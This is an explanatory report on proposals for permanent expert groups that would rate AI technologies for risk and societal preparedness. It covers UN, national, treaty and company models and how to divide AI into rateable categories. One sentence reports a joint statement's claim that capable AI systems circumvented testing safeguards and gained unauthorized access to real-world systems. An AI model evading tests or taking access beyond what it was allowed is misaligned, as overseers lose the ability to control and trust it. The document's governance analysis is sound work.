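# Standing working groups that track the risks of AI technologies and society's preparedness for them

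## What a standing AI risk working group is and who has proposed one

A standing AI risk working group is a permanent body of experts that rates each AI technology on its risk and on societal preparedness, which is how well a society can prevent, absorb and recover from the harm the technology might do. The group revises these ratings as circumstances change and uses them to decide which technologies carry unacceptable risk, meaning a risk too great to permit under present conditions, whatever the benefits. AI agents are an obvious early candidate for review. These systems plan and use tools over many steps to reach a goal, with little human direction, so their mistakes include actions as well as wrong answers.

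No existing body does all of this. The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI, the European Union has its own panel that can alert regulators, and several governments run institutes that test AI models. Researchers, think tanks and heads of government have since 2021 proposed other bodies that would do parts of this work.

### The basic terms

A hazard is something that can cause harm, however likely it is to do so. A river flood is one example. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, so a flood that fills a few cellars every other spring and a flood that washes away the bridge once a century can be risks of similar size. Preparedness is separate from the hazard. If two towns on the same river bend face the same floods, the one with a levee, sirens and a rebuilding fund is better prepared.

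Many writers call preparedness resilience, and it has several parts. A nursing home on low ground adds to the town's vulnerability, meaning the background conditions that make people more likely to be hurt. Boats, shelters and available money are coping capacity, which helps in the days just after a flood. Stricter building rules and a higher levee are adaptive capacity, because they reduce the damage over years. The town may also set a threshold in advance, such as starting evacuation when the gauge reads four metres. An alert is a warning that the gauge keeper sends out between the yearly flood reports. The council has judged a risk unacceptable if it refuses to license a hospital on the lowest meadow, however cheap the land.

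A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, including dangerous tasks. Choosing what to rate is harder. "AI" is too broad a category to rate usefully, so an AI technology here means a kind of system or use narrow enough to receive its own score, such as agents that act online with a user's credentials. Such an agent might pay the wrong person, or a criminal might hijack it. Whether that is tolerable depends partly on how often it happens and partly on whether banks can reverse the payments. Better defences can therefore make an unacceptable risk acceptable, even if the technology doesn't change.

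### The case for a permanent group

Governments have mostly relied on commissions and similar groups that report once and dissolve, convening experts when a development in AI catches their attention. Whittlestone and Clark (2021) criticised this approach in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* as too ad hoc and too slow. They accepted that a one-off panel can be the best choice where people know very little, or where a field has just changed several times in quick succession. They objected that much of what a panel might usefully study is visible only through continuous monitoring, so a government that doesn't do this may not know which panel to convene.

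Findings about AI systems also go out of date. In 2018 the Gender Shades audit of commercial computer vision products found that they performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its system in response. The following year NIST, the US standards agency, evaluated more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found significant demographic disparities. Each result described the products as they were at the time, and vendors keep updating their products with new data. Whittlestone and Clark concluded that one-time checks are not enough to show that a system still meets a requirement.

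Proposed intervals between assessments have been getting shorter. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, typically takes five to seven years to produce a report. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) proposed a report on advanced AI at least once a year. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) proposed one every six months, with extra reports in between. Both intervals are judgements about the pace of the field, and neither paper measured how quickly findings go out of date.

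According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the UN panel warned in July 2026 that governments need scientific evidence to govern AI well, but may lose the chance to act if they wait until that evidence is conclusive. The panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio added that AI capabilities were outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt. A standing group faces the same dilemma but can handle it better than a commission, because it can publish a provisional rating based on limited evidence and correct it six months later. A commission publishes only one report, so it must either guess or say little when the evidence is limited.

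*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments need to know when to restrain AI development before anyone builds a directly catastrophic system or one that can automate AI research. Systems that automate research would require officials to monitor the running of models as well as their training. The paper therefore calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, with legal protection for whistleblowers. It also concedes that work on threat models is at an early stage and that benchmarks often miss important capabilities. Any standing group would face the same limits and could still be surprised by new risks.

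The United States chose a temporary body in October 2026. The White House's AI task force, also known as the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter and began a 120-day window (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology for a report on AI risk in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and model control and accountability. It has also told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Counted from the first meeting, the window closes in mid-February 2027. A report on that schedule would describe AI as it stood that winter, and someone else would have to track when later changes made it outdated.

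### The objection from existing bodies

Governments already have regulators, and several have AI institutes with technical staff and working relations with the companies. A new group might duplicate their work and compete for the same few specialists. Pouget and colleagues raised a similar concern about the institutes, saying that work on an international report could take resources from their core tasks. Whittlestone and Clark thought a minimal version of their scheme could consist of extra funding for teams inside existing agencies. They also said a separate body could fail if its measurements never reached the officials who make the decisions.

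The reply rests mainly on independence. According to an Associated Press report carried by PBS News in November 2026 (*Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026), staff at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the US Commerce Department, were reporting informally to a White House office. Openness is a related problem. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, the most advanced ones, in August 2026 but had not made it public the following month (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The institutes' reach is also limited. When Pouget and colleagues wrote, ten countries and the EU had committed to setting up institutes, and most other countries had no prospect of one. Pouget and colleagues rated the network of institutes "mixed" on independence and "weak" on global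 inclusiveness.

This is a good argument for placing the final judgement outside the institutes. It supports permanence less strongly, because the American centre came under pressure even though it is meant to be independent. A standing group paid by a government would face the same pressure unless its mandate protected it. The objection is strongest for testing, because the institutes already have the skills to do it. A standing group would do better to use their results than to repeat their work. The rest of its job would be to compare technologies, rate preparedness and publish its findings.

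### Government monitoring: Whittlestone and Clark, 2021

Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic addressed their proposal to national governments. They defined measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty, and monitoring as repeating a measurement over time to detect changes. Government teams would analyse AI systems already in use for bias, lack of robustness and dual uses. They would also follow research for signs of future developments, tracking benchmark scores, publication counts, dataset sizes and the computing power used in training.

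Some of the warnings would come from comparing trends. If AI tools for attacking computer systems were developing much faster than tools for defending them, a government might act to correct the balance. This comparison is the closest the 2021 paper comes to rating preparedness, although its authors did not present it that way.

Whittlestone and Clark expected monitoring to work mostly by providing information, which governments could use to rank products by fairness, direct research money, or check whether a system met existing regulation. The monitoring teams themselves would not ban anything. They would generally study what an ordinary customer could obtain, without privileged access to companies' internal intellectual property, though there was some room for confidential exchanges about security threats. That limit suited a time when the pressing cases were facial recognition and deepfakes,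 but it works less well for models that may be dangerous before anyone can buy them.

They advised starting with small pilot projects, each with a named official who needed the results, to keep the work connected to policy. They predicted that otherwise private firms would fund measurement schemes that served their own commercial interests, and governments would be caught by surprise and legislate in a hurry.

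### Two reports: Carnegie, 2024

Three years later, the discussion had moved to international reports. At a summit in Bletchley Park in November 2023, the UK, with the support of 28 countries and the EU, had commissioned a scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, led by Bengio. Pouget and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace after a workshop with Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, praised the report but listed its limits. It covered only general-purpose AI, leaving out recommendation algorithms and facial recognition. It drew only on published sources, which excluded company secrets and classified data. Its initial mandate lasted one year.

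Their main argument was that no single institution could do the whole job. Including every country wins political support but slows the work. Peer review protects rigour, but insisting on it excludes the newest information, much of which is held by companies. They therefore proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad one on a cycle of several years, with governments closely involved, much as they are in the IPCC. A separate body with a permanent home and an enduring mandate would publish a yearly report on the risks of advanced AI alone. Independent academics would have editorial control, and the body would synthesise existing research rather than conduct its own studies.

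Neither report would judge what should be permitted. Ideally, according to the proposal, the assessments would be relevant to policy but neutral about it, because prescribing action would damage the scientists' credibility and draw them into international politics. This concern has some basis. Even the interim version of the UK-led report, which took care to set out areas of uncertainty and debate, drew a dissent from the Irish representative, who found its general tone "excessively negative". A group that declares a technology unacceptable gives up the protection of neutrality, so it needs a strong reason to do so. The best reason is that governments may otherwise read a careful description of a danger without anyone taking responsibility for deciding what to do about it.

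### Four working groups for the UN: Oxford, 2025

Morse and colleagues, at the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative, proposed a three-tier plan while UN member states were negotiating the rules of the scientific panel. Forty member states would sit on an advisory council. Below it, an expert committee of 15 to 20 people with no current ties to industry or government would write a yearly report. Four working groups, each with another 15 to 20 experts, would supply the material for the report. Up to three members of each group could have ties to industry, so that the group learns of developments early.

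The groups would cover capabilities and risks, impacts on economy and society, access to AI, and AI for the UN's development goals. The capabilities and risks group comes closest to a standing risk group. It would seek an agreed definition of risk, broad enough to include malicious use, malfunction and loss of control, and would suggest "possible thresholds" for evaluating capabilities and risk. The access group would train workers and help governments build capacity. Most of this work concerns adopting AI, and skill at using AI agents doesn't necessarily prepare a country to recover from their failures.

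The council can amend the experts' text only by a two-thirds vote, which means 27 states if all 40 take part, though any single state may add a footnote of dissent. Final approval also takes two-thirds if consensus fails, so 14 states could hold up the yearly report. The working groups would publish six-monthly reports and shorter special ones without a council vote, so a warning about a particular technology could reach the public while governments were still arguing over the summary. The whole structure would be advisory, and no state or company would have to act when a system crossed one of the thresholds.

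In August 2025, the UN adopted the resolution creating its International Scientific Panel on AI, ending a process that began with the Secretary-General's advisory body in 2023 (The Global Observatory, *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, 2025).

### A White House working group: the Future of Life Institute, 2026

On 4 May 2026 the *New York Times* reported that the White House was considering an executive order to create an "AI working group" that could oversee the testing of powerful systems before release. The next day the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works to steer technology away from extreme, large-scale risks, backed the idea and asked for more (Hardin, 2026, *White House working group on AI*). The immediate cause was Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong cyber capabilities. Anthropic had decided not to release it broadly, and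 the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, argued that no single company should be free to make such a choice.

Aguirre wanted a group, led by impartial experts and drawing on the whole of government, to help determine which evaluations and guardrails a model needs before release. Aguirre also wanted the measures to be enforceable and the review to have "real teeth". Of the five proposals, this is the most direct call for power over releases and the least detailed about method. Aguirre, who was still waiting for details from the White House, did not specify how the group would judge a risk too great, who would count as impartial, or how long the group would last.

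The administration's next step was milder. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reported that the June 2026 order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. The framework is voluntary, so companies can decline a review.

### The call by 21 countries and the European Commission, September 2026

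The proposal backed by the most governments is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a joint statement. By 21 September, leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the President of the European Commission had signed it. Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries a day later in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The signatories wrote that capable AI systems had recently circumvented testing safeguards and gained unauthorized access to real-world systems.

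They want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and independent evaluators to have enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. The request most relevant to a standing group is for UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross thresholds.

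Convening is a modest power, but it goes further than the Carnegie and Oxford proposal because a capability test would trigger a political meeting. The signatories left open who would set the thresholds and what the states would do after meeting. The word "explore" also commits nobody to founding anything. By 22 September, the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed, so the signatories did not include the countries where most of the leading developers work. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute called the leaders' proposal and the offer by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to admit on-site inspectors excellent first steps. But Brakel (2026) insisted in *We must pressure AI companies* that oversight had to be independent and binding, and that governments must not shield the companies from liability in exchange.

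### What the proposals cover

| Proposal | Risk | Preparedness | Verdict on unacceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government monitoring, Whittlestone and Clark | Yes, through measures of capability and impact | In part, by comparing attack with defence | No |
| Yearly independent report, Pouget and colleagues | Yes, for advanced AI only | No | No, neutral on policy |
| Four UN working groups, Morse and colleagues | Yes, with possible thresholds | In part, through training and capacity building | No, advisory only |
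| White House working group, Hardin | Yes, before release | No | Implied by an enforceable review |
| International institution, September 2026 call | Yes, through testing and thresholds | In part, through access to expertise | No, states meet and decide |

None of the five proposals covers all three tasks. All of them deal with risk, but only the Future of Life Institute's implies a power to stop something. The largest gap is preparedness, which no proposal would have anyone score. The proposals also don't provide for a separate, regularly updated rating of each AI technology, although Whittlestone and Clark's plan to track the maturity of AI in chosen domains comes close. Under any of these proposals, experts could report that agents with access to bank accounts were growing more capable and more error-prone, but nobody would be responsible for finding out whether the banks could cope.

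## Setting up the group: mandate, members and host

The founders of a standing group must decide what it may say, who chooses its members, how it handles their outside interests, who funds it, who hosts it and how it divides the work. The United Nations has made all of these choices for its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and several weaknesses appeared within ten months. Three other bodies chose differently: the technology panel of the Montreal Protocol (the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer), the former Office of Technology Assessment of the US Congress, and the Safety Advisory Group inside OpenAI.

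### What the group may say

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), resolution 79/325, sets out the UN panel's rules. The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They synthesise existing research in one summary report a year and can add shorter briefs when they see a need. They did this for AI agents in September 2026, according to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so members can describe what happens when agents get access to bank accounts but can't tell a government to forbid it.

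At a UN briefing in June 2026, the EU and the UK both asked the panel's co-chairs how the panel would tell governments that its findings called for action without overstepping its mandate (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). The UN has not given anyone the job of deciding whether a growing risk has become too great.

As a middle course between reporting findings and advising on policy, governments can set the criteria for an unacceptable risk and ask the experts only whether a given technology meets them. The Montreal Protocol's technology panel works roughly this way. It doesn't recommend policy, but it judges whether a country's request to keep using a banned chemical meets criteria that the treaty's parties have agreed on. This looks like the best available mandate for a group that rates AI, because the experts' verdict has consequences while governments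 still decide what counts as an unacceptable risk.

The UN panel also has to leave out military AI. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) read this as excluding the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies, to the extent that it concerns the military domain. Military and civilian uses of software are hard to separate. Yoshua Bengio told the Assembly that cyberattacks by criminals and terrorists were a proper subject for the report, although an agent that finds flaws in a hospital's network could also find them in an enemy's. A rating group with the same limit would have to score only part of what such an agent can do, and it should publish that limit beside the score.

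A consensus report can obscure disagreement among a group's members. Bengio's co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, warned the Assembly that the consensus report would give "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She also said that members could register dissent and that it stayed visible, but outsiders may struggle to find it. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) complains that the published text presents a smooth consensus and notes only that no member has to endorse every point. It calls on the panel to publish how it weighs evidence, what counts as consensus and what the minority thinks.

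Tony Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, explained that governments couldn't agree on detailed operating principles for the panel and adopted a vague founding resolution instead. The panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write the rules on conflicts of interest, report approval and the role of experts, while also producing the reports. In the IPCC, all member states decide these rules together.

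### Who chooses the members

The UN began with an open call in September and October 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to its *FAQ*. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The Secretary-General then recommended 40 people to the General Assembly. Under the resolution, no more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation, and none could work for the UN. The list also had to balance regions and genders, and it included 19 women and 21 men.

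The Assembly founded the panel by consensus in August 2025, but voted on the appointments in February 2026. The vote was 117 to 2, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine objected to the presence of a Russian expert on AI regulation. Lauren Lovelace of the US mission called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. Lovelace also said that the US would not cede authority to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and criticised the selection as not transparent.

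The charge of overreach is weak, since the panel can't dictate anything. The complaint about transparency is stronger. An open call shows who could apply, but not why one applicant was chosen over another. The Assembly also received exactly 40 names for 40 places, so states could accept or reject the slate but had no real choice among candidates. A future group could answer much of this criticism by publishing a short reason for each appointment.

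Oweke negotiated over the panel on behalf of a bloc of 134 developing countries. By Oweke's account, the bloc wanted governments to have some say over the panel's administration and more say in nominating experts, while richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke argues that heavy government involvement damages such a body's scientific credibility, but that its findings may be of no use to policymakers if it works in complete isolation. The IPCC handles both risks by letting governments shape the questions and approve the summaries while scientists keep control of the evidence. This makes its assessment cycle long, too long for any group that rates AI agents.

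Even the states that voted yes wanted different things. According to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, China urged the panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue and Iran called for developing countries to be heard, while the EU stressed scientific excellence and independence. A rating group will face the same disagreement over its agenda. It seems safest to let governments decide which technologies the group reviews, and in what order, but to exclude them from scoring sessions.

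The American vote shows that no procedure for selecting members can guarantee the panel access to information. Two American professors sit on the panel, but they don't represent the US government, and a large majority in the Assembly doesn't oblige the leading developers or their home government to share anything.

All 40 members of the panel serve from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. Unless the Assembly reappoints some members, the panel will lose all its experience at once. Staggered terms, with a third of the members leaving each year, would avoid this. The panel itself may not be permanent, because the Assembly may reconsider its terms of reference in a review due in 2027.

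### Rules on conflicts of interest

Candidates for the UN panel had to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep these disclosures up to date. As UN experts, they also promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. The limit of two members per affiliation gives some further protection, but it doesn't limit how many members come from the industry as a whole. Oweke counted four of the 40 members whose primary jobs were at large US technology firms.

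At the June briefing, the EU asked what the panel did in practice about such ties. Ressa, answering several questions about independence together, listed a balanced membership, service as individuals, collective drafting and continued contact with every region. These are reasonable safeguards against one person steering a report, but none of them specifies when a member must step aside.

Tucker and colleagues found no published declarations of members' interests in the preliminary report. They stressed that this was not evidence of capture, and they compared the panel's approach with three older practices. The European Medicines Agency keeps a searchable public database of each expert's disclosure form. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. At the IPCC, individuals submit confidential disclosure forms to a standing committee for review.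 Tucker and colleagues preferred a public database like the European Medicines Agency's, together with a standing committee and rules on recusal, because disclosure alone doesn't stop anyone from taking part in a decision.

According to the InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, allegations of conflict or bias can undermine a report however competent the panel behind it. Four days after the UN panel released its brief on agents, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies it had assessed. Full declarations of interest, published when members were appointed, would have let readers weigh those ties before reading the findings.

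A disclosure form works better for shares and salaries than for intellectual commitments. Someone who has argued for ten years that agents are dangerous, or that the fear is overblown, may have no financial interest to declare. Tucker and colleagues thought that the preliminary report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk mirrored the research agendas of some prominent members, though they did not doubt those members' integrity. The practical remedy is to appoint people who have argued opposing positions and to publish how the group picks its priorities.

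Excluding everyone with a link to industry would be simpler, but the group would lose people who know how the newest systems behave. The Oxford plan by Morse and colleagues admits a few people from industry to the working groups but not to the main committee, and the same split would suit a rating group well. An engineer from a company that sells AI agents could explain to a subgroup how agents fail, but would not be present when the main panel scores them.

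### Money and members' time

The General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources", which means without a new budget. The Assembly also encouraged states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions and disclose them. The preliminary report thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, and says the panel could not have done its work without them. Tucker and colleagues noted that the report gives neither the amounts nor the conditions of this support. They also found it awkward that a body worried about concentrated power depends on three rich countries and a fund built on technology wealth. They suggested paying contributions into a common pool so that no donor's money could be linked to a particular report.

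Panel members appear to have spent a great deal of time on the work. Between their first meeting on 3 March 2026 and the release of the preliminary report on 1 July, they held more than 60 virtual meetings and a three-day meeting in Madrid. Bengio said most members attended two or three meetings a week. He called the Madrid meeting vital and asked member states to keep funding meetings like it. The resolution does not provide for paying the members.

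A group that issues ratings would need more time than this. If it reviewed a dozen technologies twice a year, it would have to issue a rating about every two weeks, and the affected companies could challenge each one. Volunteers with full-time jobs could hardly keep that up for three years. The group would need at least some paid members, or a paid technical staff large enough to prepare each file so that the volunteers only had to judge it.

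### Choosing a host

A host supplies staff, offices and a legal home, but it can also put pressure on the group. Oweke described UN agencies competing for shrinking donor funds, defending their mandates and lobbying governments for new ones. Member states were therefore unwilling to give the panel's secretariat to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and tried to spread the work across the agencies that deal with AI. The office nevertheless coordinates the secretariat, with staff from other agencies.

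The UN has provided some protection for the panel's independence. The secretariat doesn't direct the scientific work, and the panel's findings don't need UN approval. Three people who help edit and draft answer to the panel on content and to the United Nations University on administration. Nine rapporteurs come from other parts of the UN, including agencies with their own AI programmes, and the published safeguard for drafting staff doesn't mention them. Tucker and colleagues still wanted a clear firewall, because the coordinating office has its own policy mandate.

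Other hosts have different drawbacks. Pouget and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), considered the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) experienced in this kind of work but somewhat exclusive, and the International Science Council less entangled in geopolitics but less well funded. A single government can also act as host, as Britain did when it commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* with an international advisory panel. One ministry can then start the work quickly, but it can also end it. The European Union set up its own expert panel under its AI Act, and the panel can alert the regulator to systemic risks, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) describes.

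The US Office of Technology Assessment is the best-known case of a host closing its own adviser. Congress created the office in 1972 because it wanted technical advice that didn't come from the president's agencies. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, formed its board. Committee chairs usually requested the studies, and the board approved them. For each study, the staff recruited an advisory panel of outside experts and interested parties, who commented on the work but didn't have to endorse it. The reports laid out policy options but didn't choose between them. The office produced about 750 reports and related studies.

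Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994 on a promise to shrink government, and they started with Congress's own budget. The Office of Technology Assessment cost only about $20 million a year, but critics complained that its studies duplicated work done elsewhere and often arrived too late to inform votes. Some conservatives had distrusted it since the 1980s, when it published sceptical reports on Ronald Reagan's missile defence plan. Amo Houghton, a Republican representative, won a House vote to keep it going on less money, but the Senate refused, and the office closed in September 1995. Congress never repealed the law that created it but has declined to fund it since.

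The balanced board protected the office's reports from party control, but it couldn't protect the budget, because a single legislature had founded the office, used its work and provided all its funding. In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), Bruce Bimber linked the office's neutrality to its need to serve many committees and both parties. That neutrality may also have left it with few members of Congress willing to defend it. An AI group that called a popular product unacceptable would make more enemies than the office did, so relying on a yearly vote by one legislature would be risky. Funding from several governments, committed for about five years, would be safer. No single funder can close the UN panel, but its funding is also insecure because nobody is obliged to contribute.

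### Dividing the work: the ozone committees

The UN panel organised itself into seven thematic working groups, which cover AI science, uses in society, the economy, security and the environment, human rights and democracy, individual flourishing and child safety, and governance. Members ranked the groups they wished to join, and each group had a volunteer facilitator who had no more say than other members. Everyone could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. A small editorial team, with at least one volunteer from every group, handled urgent decisions.

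This worked well enough for a survey but suits ratings less well. An agent that acts online with a user's credentials falls under the groups on AI science, security, the economy and governance, but none of them has to judge it. The groups are also small. If each member belongs to only one group, the groups average fewer than six people, compared with 15 to 20 in the Oxford plan.

The Montreal Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel instead gives each sector of technology a standing committee. These committees have covered foams, fire suppression, refrigeration and air conditioning, medical and chemical uses, and methyl bromide, a gas farmers use to kill soil pests. Each one follows its sector for years and learns which substitutes work, what they cost and who still uses the old chemical. The main panel has about 20 members, mostly the committees' co-chairs and a few senior experts.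 Counting the committees' members, the total is well over a hundred.

Governments nominate the panel's members, and the treaty's parties appoint them for renewable terms of up to four years. Committee co-chairs choose the ordinary members after consulting the panel and the candidate's government, aiming for a balance between developed and developing countries. Many members work for companies that make or use the chemicals or their replacements. Members serve as individuals and declare their interests every year, and the treaty's secretariat publishes the declarations. The treaty's trust fund can pay the travel costs of members from developing countries. Other members rely on their employers or governments to pay, which favours people whose employers have something to gain.

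Including industry has had benefits. Edward Parson argued in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) that the technology panels both reported on alternatives and helped make them practical, because engineers from different firms worked on shared problems there. The members also knew which claims about cost and difficulty were exaggerated, and competitors with a substitute to sell had a strong incentive to point this out.

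The committees' most delicate job is judging requests for exemptions. A country that wants to keep making or importing a banned chemical for an essential use must show that its request meets criteria set in 1992. The use must be necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and there must be no available substitute that is technically and economically feasible and acceptable for health and the environment. The country must also have taken all economically feasible steps to reduce the use and the emissions, and existing stocks must be too small to meet the need.

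The country sends its request to the secretariat, and the relevant committee checks it against these criteria and can ask for more information. It may support the full amount, a smaller amount or none. Its advice goes through the main panel to a working group of all the parties, and then to their annual meeting, which decides. Asthma inhalers were the classic case. Patients needed them and the early ones used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as a propellant, so the parties allowed limited CFC production for years while companies developed replacements.

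Methyl bromide was harder, because the criteria for exempting it include whether losing the gas would cause significant market disruption. Countries asked for about 18,700 tonnes for 2005, when the ban took effect in developed countries, and the parties allowed about 16,000. In 2004 the parties ordered a review of the committee's working procedures. Experts tend to face the most pressure when their advice determines who can keep selling a product, and an AI group would have to expect the same.

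The panel's findings also influence decisions because the treaty requires the parties to reassess their controls at least every four years, using information from their expert panels. The parties can then speed up the phase-out of a chemical the treaty already covers. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting. The change binds every party without further ratification. The UN panel on AI, by contrast, presents its annual report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting that cannot regulate or enforce.

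For AI, the ozone model would mean a committee on agents that includes engineers who build them and people from the banks and hospitals affected by them. If governments had banned agents from making payments without supervision, the committee could judge whether a hospital's request to keep using such an agent met the agreed test for an exemption. Because a company can change its agent overnight, unlike a chemical such as CFC-11, which stays the same, an exemption would need to name a version and expire quickly.

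### A group inside a company

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group works much closer to the technology than any of these bodies. The April 2025 version of the company's Preparedness Framework describes the group's role, and uses "preparedness" to mean the company's own readiness, not society's. The group reviews tests of a model's dangerous capabilities, along with the safeguards against them, and advises whether those safeguards are sufficient. Its members are senior staff appointed by the company's leadership for one-year terms. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can reject the group's advice. A board committee oversees the process and can review decisions.

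Members of a working group inside an AI company can study a model before its public release, and the company can delay the release while they do so. The UN panel has neither advantage. But the company group's members are paid by the company whose product they assess, and the executive who wants to launch it can overrule them. The group also has no mandate to compare rival products or to find out whether banks are ready for them.

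Weak oversight is common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for risk governance was 20%. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. It was often unclear who made the final decision or could veto it. These scores measure written commitments, so a company may do better or worse in practice. A company that matched the best score achieved on each governance criterion would score 75%, which suggests that stronger rules are feasible.

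A standing group should ask for reports from internal groups like OpenAI's, because they contain evidence nobody else has. It should treat these reports like a manufacturer's test results and reach its own rating.

### Signs that a set-up is failing

An outsider can check most of these points during the group's first year, largely from public documents.

- Members stop attending, or the secretariat writes the drafts and members only approve them. Publishing attendance makes this visible early.
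- The group collects declarations of interest but keeps them private, or it rates several companies' products and no member ever steps aside.
- Nobody has promised money for the following year, or one payer supplies more than half of it.
- Staff who draft the findings answer on content to an office that has its own AI policy to promote.
- No single company exceeds its quota of members, but people from the same industry fill a large share of the seats.
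- Every report is unanimous, although the members disagreed in public before they joined.
- A technology such as AI agents comes up in several subgroups, and no chair can give the date of its next rating.
- Studies regularly appear after the decision they were meant to inform.
- The group can't name an official or a meeting that has to respond to its findings.
- The countries where the leading developers work boycott the group, and it has no other way to get information from the companies.

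## Dividing AI into technologies that can be rated separately

The members of a standing group have to agree on what to rate. Even a single general-purpose model is too broad to rate as a whole, because it can answer questions in a chatbot, write and run software in a coding agent, or pick out targets for a weapon. A single score for all three would be of little use to a bank regulator or a defence ministry.

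*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent AI agents and found that nearly all of them run on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. Three ratings, one for each family, would therefore cover almost the whole market. Rating products individually would require 30 for these agents alone, and the index started from 95 candidates.

### Four ways to divide AI

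A group can divide AI by model, by capability, by use or by system design.

Dividing by model suits risks that appear in every product built on a model, such as a tendency to reproduce private data from its training. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that fixing such problems once in the model is more reliable than having every company that builds on it make its own fix. Testers also have only a handful of leading models to study. However, a model rating doesn't cover what happens when another company connects the model to tools and accounts. It may also be unclear which model's rating applies to a product, since nine of the 30 indexed agents let customers choose among model providers.

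A division by capability sorts AI systems by what they can do, such as finding flaws in software or helping someone make a pathogen. A working group can then compare rival systems on one test and notice when a dangerous skill spreads from one company to the rest. But a system can have the skills for a job and still do it badly. In 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and adjusted the stock, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. A later version did better at Anthropic, then lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices and gave away a PlayStation. A test of shopkeeping skills could easily have missed how readily customers talked Claude into bad deals.

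AI systems can be divided by use, meaning their purpose and setting, such as marking exams or screening job applicants. This helps most with rating preparedness, because it shows who might be hurt and which institutions would have to cope. It works poorly for general-purpose products. Developers may not know what customers do with them, and a customer can ask for a recipe in one request and legal advice in the next.

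AI systems can be divided by design, meaning the model's tools, permissions and memory, and the points where a person must approve an action. This separates a system that recommends a payment from one that makes it. But it puts a weak model in the same category as one that is expert at hacking if their permissions match. It also leaves out how much harm an action could do, so permission to edit recipes and permission to edit prescriptions can look the same.

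California's and New York's laws on advanced AI instead distinguish between developers, placing the heaviest duties on large ones. This avoids many arguments over classification, but Gardhouse and colleagues warn that smaller companies can also build or deploy highly capable agents.

System design is the best starting point for a rating group because it shows what a system can do to the world before a person steps in. The group can divide a category further by use where the harms or defences differ sharply, as they might between shopping and medicine. It should record the model and its test results in each category's file, since a more capable model may change the rating even if the system's permissions stay the same.

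### How EU law fits agents

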